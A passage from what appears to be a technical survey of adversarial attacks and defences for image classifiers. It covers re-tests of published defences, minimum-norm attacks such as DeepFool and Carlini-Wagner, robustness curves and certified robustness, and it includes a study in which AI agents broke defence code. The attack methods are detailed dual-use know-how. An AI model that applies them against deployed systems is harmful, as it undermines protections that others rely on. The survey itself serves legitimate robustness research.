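*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts, and small changes of contrast and colour. The design was inspired by the way human eyes constantly move and take in the same object at many levels of sharpness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also noticed that when an attack changes a network's final answer from "dog" to "car", the intermediate layers often still contain mostly dog-like features. So they trained extra classifiers on those layers and combined their answers with CrossMax, a voting rule that limits the influence of any single overconfident vote.

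Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Attacks on the classifier also changed images in ways that people could interpret, as attacks on adversarially trained networks do. They hypothesised that a model with this property will be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code and first checked whether the original test was reliable. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They then retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time.

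They then built a stronger attack in stages and measured accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the votes instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

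The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation, which suggests that this voting rule worked more by hiding the gradient than by making the classifier robust. The remaining 11% accuracy is still above the standard network's 0.0% on RobustBench, so the design may give some real robustness. The result also counts against the hypothesis about interpretable changes, because attacks produced such changes even though the classifier had little robustness.

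Fort found a bug in the first version of this re-test that had allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported 78% and 51% for models with adversarial training, but they had not released those models, and the re-test did not cover them.

### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise from images step by step. Nie and colleagues introduced a defence called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds noise to the incoming image to drown out any perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

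DiffPure is random and makes dozens of network passes for every image. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every pass, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by computing the gradient with an equation solver but loses some accuracy. Three later groups used better gradients: Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*; Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*; and Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

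| Test of DiffPure | Source of the gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Backpropagation through a process with fewer steps | 46.84% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Backpropagation through every step | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Backpropagation through every step, with 50 runs per image to settle the answer | 42.75% |

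Each of the three re-tests used about 510 images, giving a standard error of about two percentage points. The differences among them therefore mean little, but the drop from 70.64% is far larger than the standard error. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and only 100 images, Du and colleagues measured 22%, compared with the original 40.93%. Lee and Kim also showed that AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of random defences. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients.

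Attackers can overstate their results too. In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang, Song and Li reported that their attack had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues repeated the attack, ran the defence 50 times on each attacked image and measured 61.57%. If a classifier is randomised, an attacker who stops at its first wrong answer will count some chance errors as successes.

Some of DiffPure's robustness seems to be real. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a purifier of this kind on CIFAR-10 with its random numbers fixed, so that the attacker knew every draw in advance. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with fresh randomness, 59.3% when PGD averaged over draws, and 23.7% with the draws fixed. The last figure is better read as an estimate of how much protection is left once the randomness no longer hides the gradient. It is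 not a fair score for the defence in use, because attackers normally know how a defence generates its random numbers but not the numbers themselves.

Their measurements also suggest that this protection comes from shrinking the differences between similar images, not from restoring the original. In one test, purification increased an attacked image's L2 distance to the original from 1.08 to 3.64. But with the randomness fixed, the purifier moved slightly different copies of an image to nearly the same place, shrinking a cloud of copies from an L2 radius of 1.0 to 0.24. A typical perturbation therefore reaches the classifier at about a quarter of its original length, so an attacker actually needs a larger one. Purifiers that shrank the cloud more were also more robust.

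Results for newer purifiers are mixed. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested filters made from image-compression networks. One resisted attacks that used its true gradients but failed against attacks that used smooth stand-ins, a clear case of masking. Another, built to produce realistic images, kept most of its accuracy, and its true gradients gave the best attack or close to it, as expected when nothing is masked. In *TARO* (2026), a DiffPure variant had 0.0% accuracy under an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes to the image. The figure does not belong in the table above because the attack is limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. The new purifier proposed in *TARO* did substantially better in its designers' own tests.

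### Automated testing

Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and names only two kinds of defence that withstand adaptive tests: adversarial training and defences that come with a proof. It describes serious limits of both. Most of the attacks that broke defences took experts a lot of manual work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that this work could not be automated because each defence needed its own attack.

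A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that automates part of the job by searching through combinations of components from earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether AI agents could break defences on their own. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it had to perturb within a standard budget. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell to less than half its accuracy on clean images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet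 broke 18 of the simplified ones but fewer of the real ones.

Most failures on real defences happened before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

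These results date from March 2025. The main obstacle was old and messy code, and AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so 21% is probably far too low for the models of late 2026. An agent's failure is also only weak evidence that a defence is robust, because a better attack may still succeed.

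## How is the smallest perturbation that fools a network measured?

A test with a fixed budget shows only whether the attack succeeded on each image within that budget. If an attack succeeds with a budget of 8/255, the test does not show whether 2/255 would have been enough. To find out how far a defence has moved the decision boundary, researchers need the size of the minimum perturbation for each image, which is the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer. Attacks give upper limits on this size and proofs give lower limits, but for large networks these limits are usually far apart.

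### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Take an image x with the correct label y. The attacker can try to solve either of two problems:

- Fixed budget: find any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the network give x + δ a label other than y.
- Minimum norm: find the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖ that does so.

In both cases every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. If the network already misclassifies x, the minimum perturbation is zero.

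Finding the smallest perturbation that fools a network also determines whether an attack can succeed at any given budget. If the minimum is 5/255, an attack can succeed at any budget of 5/255 or more, but at none below. Searching within a fixed budget is easier because the attacker can use the whole budget and only has to maximize the loss, whereas a minimum-norm search has to change the label while keeping the perturbation small.

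### AutoAttack and the fixed budget

Most published robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, which works on the fixed-budget problem. Its designers, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many misleading tests to two weaknesses of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. The other is the usual loss, which becomes flat when a network is very confident. Suppose three classes have scores of 10, 7 and 4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no answer, but the probability of the top class then rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero, which is a simple form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss based on a ratio:

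ratio loss = −(correct score − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, this is −3/6 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication.

AutoAttack has four parts, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far.
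2. The same algorithm with a version of the ratio loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image. It also aims at nine classes in turn.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches, keeps those that help, and runs the network up to 5,000 times.

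The first three use 100 steps per run. The fourth is there mainly to catch defences that spoil the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

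On networks that don't mask their gradients, the extra attacks add little. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that plain PGD on ImageNet typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench obtains with its ensemble. They also cut PGD's computation by up to 96%, without changing the result, by stopping the attack when it starts to repeat itself. When PGD fails on an image, it often ends up jumping between the same few points on the edge of the perturbation budget. With a fixed step size and no randomness, once it returns to an earlier point it will repeat the same steps forever.

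### DeepFool

Minimum-norm attacks need a different kind of search. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeatedly applies the formula for the distance to a linear boundary. At the current image it treats the network as linear, calculates the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and takes it. For two classes and the L2 norm the step is

step = −(margin ÷ ‖gradient‖²) × gradient

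where the gradient is that of the score margin. If the label hasn't changed, DeepFool computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the step.

Suppose that after the image has moved a distance d along the gradient, the margin is 3 − 2d + d²/4. The boundary is at d = 2. At the start the margin is 3 and the slope is −2, so the first step has length 1.5. There the margin is 0.56 and the slope is −1.25, so the second step adds 0.45 and brings the image to d = 1.95. A third step brings it to within 0.001 of the boundary. DeepFool finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%, because such steps can approach the boundary without crossing it.

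The method can also overshoot. If the margin is 3 − 2d − d², the boundary is at d = 1, but the starting margin and slope are the same as before. The first step of 1.5 crosses the boundary, DeepFool stops, and the perturbation is 50% larger than necessary. With thousands of dimensions, the steps may lead to a part of the boundary that isn't the closest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their method takes the step that looks best at each point and may miss the smallest perturbation.

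DeepFool still found much smaller perturbations than the one-step sign attack. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for a sign attack just strong enough to fool the network on 90% of images. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about as small as those from the optimiser used by Szegedy and colleagues, but DeepFool took about one second per image instead of more than 50.

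### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, spent far more computation to get closer to the minimum. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they combined the size of the perturbation and the attacker's goal in one sum:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other score − target score, 0)

The target is a wrong class the attacker chooses. The second term is a penalty that becomes zero once the target has the highest score. The constant c weights the penalty relative to the size of the perturbation.

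The linear cat classifier from the first section shows what c does. Its margin is 3, and an L2 change of length d along the weights lowers the margin by 2.77d. The sum is therefore d² + c(3 − 2.77d) until the label changes, and it is smallest at d = 1.39c. With c = 0.5, the search stops at 0.69, before the boundary at 1.08. It reaches the boundary when c is about 0.78. For this classifier, any larger c gives the same answer. In a real network, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the penalty fastest, so the search ends with a larger perturbation than it needs. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, but that the perturbations grew as c rose past 1.

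They therefore looked for the smallest c that still changed the label, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. They also compared seven versions of the penalty, and the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. The best used the raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities.

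Carlini and Wagner's attacks broke defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but theirs succeeded on every image.

### The fast minimum-norm method

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoided the search over c by giving PGD a budget that changes during the attack. The budget, called the radius below, shrinks after each success and grows after each failure:

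```
δ = 0, best = none
repeat K times:
    margin = correct score − highest other score, at x + δ
    if margin < 0:                    (the label is wrong)
        best = δ, if δ is the smallest success so far
        radius = min(radius × (1 − γ), size of best)
    else if best exists:
        radius = radius × (1 + γ)
    else:
        radius = size of δ + margin ÷ dual norm of the gradient
    move δ one step in the direction that lowers the margin
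    project δ into the radius; keep pixels between 0 and 1
    reduce γ and the step size
return best
```

Until the first success, the linear distance formula sets the radius, which takes the image quickly towards the boundary. The attack then moves back and forth across the boundary. With γ = 0.05, a success at radius 0.80 lowers the radius to 0.76, and a failure there raises it to 0.798. These swings get smaller as γ falls. Meanwhile, δ keeps changing direction, so the attack can move along the boundary to a point closer to the original image.

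The attack by Pintor and colleagues needs hundreds of steps per run instead of hundreds of thousands, and it works for several norms. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it found perturbations about as small as those from the best L2 attacks, and it generally did better than existing attacks in the other norms tested.

### Why attacks give only upper limits

When any of these methods succeeds, it finds a perturbation that changes the label. The true minimum can't be larger than that perturbation, but it may be smaller, because the search may have settled on a part of the boundary that isn't the closest. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare this with looking for bugs in software, where failing to find one doesn't prove there are none. They tuned the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule of the fast minimum-norm attack separately for each of 12 robust networks and found smaller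 perturbations than the comparison attacks did.

Published robust accuracies also overestimate robustness. Pintor and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network whose designers reported 62.5% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, which later attacks lowered to 59.5%.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images whose minimum perturbation is larger than ε, so an attacker who has the minimum perturbation size for each image can draw the whole curve without running another attack.

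Here are invented L-infinity distances for five images and two networks, in units of 1/255. Network A misclassifies the first image without any attack.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
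|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Network B | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, A looks like the more robust network. At 12/255, A fails on every image while B still classifies two of the five correctly. The area under each curve equals the network's average distance, which is 7/255 for A and 9.4/255 for B, so ranking by area puts B first. Both rankings are valid, and which is more useful depends on how large a change an attacker can make.

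### Attack ensembles and changing rankings

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how much such crossings matter among real networks. They attacked 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per network in each of four norms. The norms were L2, L-infinity, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values).

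The measurement used one ensemble of minimum-norm attacks for each norm and kept the smallest perturbation that any member found for each image. Compute was counted in queries, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network, so a gradient step usually takes two. An algorithm chose the members by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack improved the results most per query. It ran on 17 of the networks, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and the other 13 networks were used for testing.

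AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined up the results to obtain its curve. They then compared both methods with the lowest curve that all the attacks in their pool could produce together. AutoAttack does not cover L0. The results for the other norms, with 12,000 queries, were:

| Norm | Test networks where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | The same at the standard budget only | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
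|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the reference curve comes from the pool they were drawn from. At the standard budget, where this bias is absent, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger in L-infinity, the norm that most defences use. The ensembles' clearest gain is in L2, where one ImageNet network kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 3, but only 15.5% under the ensemble.

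More queries helped the ensemble in every norm, though not equally. With 4,000 queries, it matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 test networks in L2, but on only 8 in L1. It needed 12,000 queries to do so on all 13 in L1.

The rankings changed considerably with the budget. In AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10 in L2, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places across the range of budgets. On ImageNet in L-infinity, all ten moved by at least two. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because robust accuracy is close to clean accuracy at very small budgets, and the networks with the best clean accuracy are often not the most robust. In L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks change order above the standard budget. The standard L-infinity ranking therefore predicts the order at larger budgets better than one would expect from the overall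 amount of movement.

The choice of norm made a larger difference. To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divided the area under each network's curve by the area under an ideal curve, built from the most robust network's distance for each image. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in L-infinity, the norm it was trained for, ranked 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. A network trained against L1 attacks ranked first in L1 and third in L0 and L2, but 16th in L-infinity.

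More queries can only lower a curve, so a test with fewer queries can sometimes settle a comparison between two networks. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older network's curve after 12,000, the full test can't reverse the order. This holds only for the attacks in the ensemble, since a new kind of attack might be more effective against the older network. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients.

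### Exact verification

A lower limit on the minimum perturbation requires a proof that no smaller change fools the network, including changes that no attack has tried. Such a proof gives a certified radius, a distance from the original image within which the network's answer cannot change.

An exact verifier translates the network and the budget into a system of constraints and passes them to a solver. The solver either proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label or returns one that does. Repeating this with different budgets finds the minimum perturbation. If the minimum lies between 0 and 8/255, one run at 4/255 halves the range, and two more narrow it to a width of 1/255.

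This can take a very long time. If each ReLU were fixed to either pass its input through or output zero, the network would be linear and the problem easy, but a perturbation can switch them. With 50 ReLUs that could go either way, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking them one by one. Even so, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case, and the paper considers exact verification out of reach for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

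Faster verifiers replace the exact set of outputs that the perturbed images can produce with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, this proves that none of the perturbations fools the network. If it contains one, a real perturbation may or may not produce it, so the verifier returns "unknown".

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets around the difficulty by changing the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs an ordinary network on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The standard deviation of the noise is σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 radius of

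R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The formula covers the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. If the runner-up has a smaller probability q, the radius increases to (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The proof works for any network because the noise limits how fast the vote can change. If the image moves slightly, the distribution of its noisy copies stays almost the same, so most of the votes do too. Specifically, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, which is 2 when σ = 0.5. If p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 2.33 and has to fall to zero before the winning label can lose its majority, so the image has to move a distance of at least 2.33/2 ≈ 1.16.

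A perturbation with an L2 length of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by only 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.76 of one of the 255 grey levels. The noise has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels. The network therefore has to recognise heavily corrupted pictures to guarantee protection against evenly spread changes too small for an image file to record. The guarantee also covers uneven changes, such as turning a single value from black to white.

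Dividing the L2 radius by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, gives a guaranteed L-infinity radius. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this conversion can give L-infinity guarantees as good as the best available. However, covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of about 6.1. With p = 0.99, that requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white.

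Sampling also limits the guarantee. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower value. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times more computation extends it by just over half. The guarantee also has a small probability of being wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

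### Lipschitz-bounded networks

For an ordinary network, dividing the margin by the slope only estimates the distance to the boundary, because the slope may be steeper a short distance away. If a designer can guarantee that the slope never exceeds some limit anywhere, the same division becomes a proof. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves its list of scores by more than L × d. For L2 perturbations this gives

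certified radius = margin ÷ (√2 · L)

The √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up's at the same time. The calculation needs only one run of the network, and the result is certain rather than probable.

Finding a useful L for an ordinary network is hard. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L, but the product grows quickly with depth. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a limit of about a million. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by using only layers that cannot increase distances, so L = 1 for the whole network. One way to do this is to make each weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Training then aims for large margins, because the guaranteed distance is proportional to the margin when L is fixed.

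Brau and colleagues compared a standard network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The standard network's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The bounded network's margin was only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24.

The best results come from LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The table compares it with BRONet, the strongest network of this type from 2025. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The third column shows the size of the change when spread evenly over all values, assuming 224-by-224 images for ImageNet.

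| Dataset | L2 radius | Grey levels per value | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 1.3 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 1.9 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.09 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

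The fractions in the second column, such as 36/255, give the length of the whole perturbation, not the change to each value. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, up from 14.2% for the previous best network in the comparison. It needed two billion weights to reach that figure, and its clean accuracy fell to 41.0%.

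Certified accuracy is also well below the accuracy that networks keep under attack. The 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench's L2 list average 76.4% under attack at a budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Part of this gap comes from real differences between the networks. The rest exists because attacks may miss some perturbations, and because a certificate assumes that the slope is as steep as the limit allows all the way to the boundary.

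Progress may depend on more data as well as larger networks. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. They know of no transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, certified at comparable radii. A transformer's standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

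Software mistakes can also make certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who built a formally verified certifier found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial perturbations within that distance. The usual algorithm for finding how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so the common shortcut of stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

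## How far have defences pushed the smallest perturbation?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has moved the typical decision boundary about eight times farther from the image. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, trained the same small network, an 18-layer ResNet-18, once on unaltered images and once against attacks of up to 8/255. They then attacked both versions with AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD at a range of L-infinity budgets and measured robust accuracy:

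| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 49.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% | 68.9% | 49.1% |

The median minimum perturbation is the budget at which half of the images are still classified correctly. It is just under 1/255 for the standard network and just under 8/255 for the robust one. A change of 1/255, the smallest an image file can record, was enough to defeat the standard network on about half of the test images. Both figures are upper limits because they come from attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed with smaller changes.

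The medians are smaller on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks with adversarial training at 4/255, all tested with AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs. At that budget, a ResNet-101 kept 42.2% accuracy, a ViT-B/16 49.7%, a ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and a Swin-L 62.3%. The median is therefore almost exactly 4/255 for the ViT-B/16 and somewhat larger for the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For GoogLeNet, a standard ImageNet network, DeepFool's average L2 perturbation is roughly a quarter of a brightness step per value. The two results use different norms, so they don't give an exact ratio, but the decision boundary is clearly much farther from the images in the adversarially trained networks.

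### The leading networks

RobustBench's most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% of images attacked at 8/255. The leaderboard tests only that perturbation size, so it does not show the median smallest perturbation that causes an error. ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 75% to 50% as the perturbation grew by about 5/255. If the leading network's accuracy falls at the same rate, its median is about 13/255.

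This network is the work of two groups. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers, 16 times the basic width and 366 million weights. It reached 73.71%. Amini and colleagues then modified it without any further training, and did the same to the leading networks on the other three lists:

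| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

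MeanSparse changes the values inside a trained network just before each nonlinear step. It first runs the training images through the network and records the mean and standard deviation of every channel (the output of one filter). It then replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. With a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, 2.15 becomes 2.0 and 2.5 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that these small variations carry little information about an ordinary picture, while an attacker can exploit many of them at once. On a standard network, the method raised accuracy at 2/255 only from 4.9% to 7.7%.

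Replacing a range of values with a constant also makes the derivative zero across that range, so MeanSparse masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore tested the robust ResNet-18 with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and MeanSparse still raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes MeanSparse would erase. MeanSparse raised accuracy by 2.0 points under this attack, compared with 2.3 points under ordinary PGD.

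These checks suggest that the improvement is probably real, but they leave some doubt about the record. Amini and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on the large network. They also describe no attack that computes derivatives by replacing the thresholding step with a smooth approximation, a method that has broken many earlier defences. The unmodified network's 73.71% is so far the safer figure.

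Bunzel noted in 2026 that the leaderboard's newest network dates from 2024. The closest result outside the leaderboard comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ViT-L/2 model is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small patches and learns how they relate. The model's clean accuracy of 95.76% is about two points higher than MeanSparse's, and it needs no thresholding step.

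Many newer methods have been reported only on smaller networks, which score much lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports a score of 51.41% for a WideResNet-34-10 with a new add-on, compared with 50.08% and 49.10% with two earlier add-ons. This gain may be useful, but it doesn't show that the method would improve a network that already scores 75%.

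### Where the gains came from

In 2017, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD. Much of the improvement since then has come from using more training images.

Robust networks overfit badly to their training images. Amini and colleagues tested another leading CIFAR-10 network on its training and test images. Without an attack, it classified 99.2% of the training images and 93.3% of the test images correctly. Under attack at 8/255, the figures fell to 93.4% and 73.9%, so about a fifth of its accuracy under attack did not carry over to new images.

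CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use diffusion models to generate tens or hundreds of millions of similar ones. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a ViT-B/2, a smaller version of their transformer. Robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9% with the original images alone, 71.3% with an equal mix and 73.8% with 90% synthetic images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%. Part of this gain probably comes from the test's design, because Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping, which makes overfitting likely on a small dataset.

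A comparison between separate projects also suggests a large benefit from synthetic training images. An older copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists an 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images at 58.50%, about nine points above the robust ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues.

Other changes have added less individually:

| Change | Network | Robust accuracy before | After |
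|---|---|---|---|
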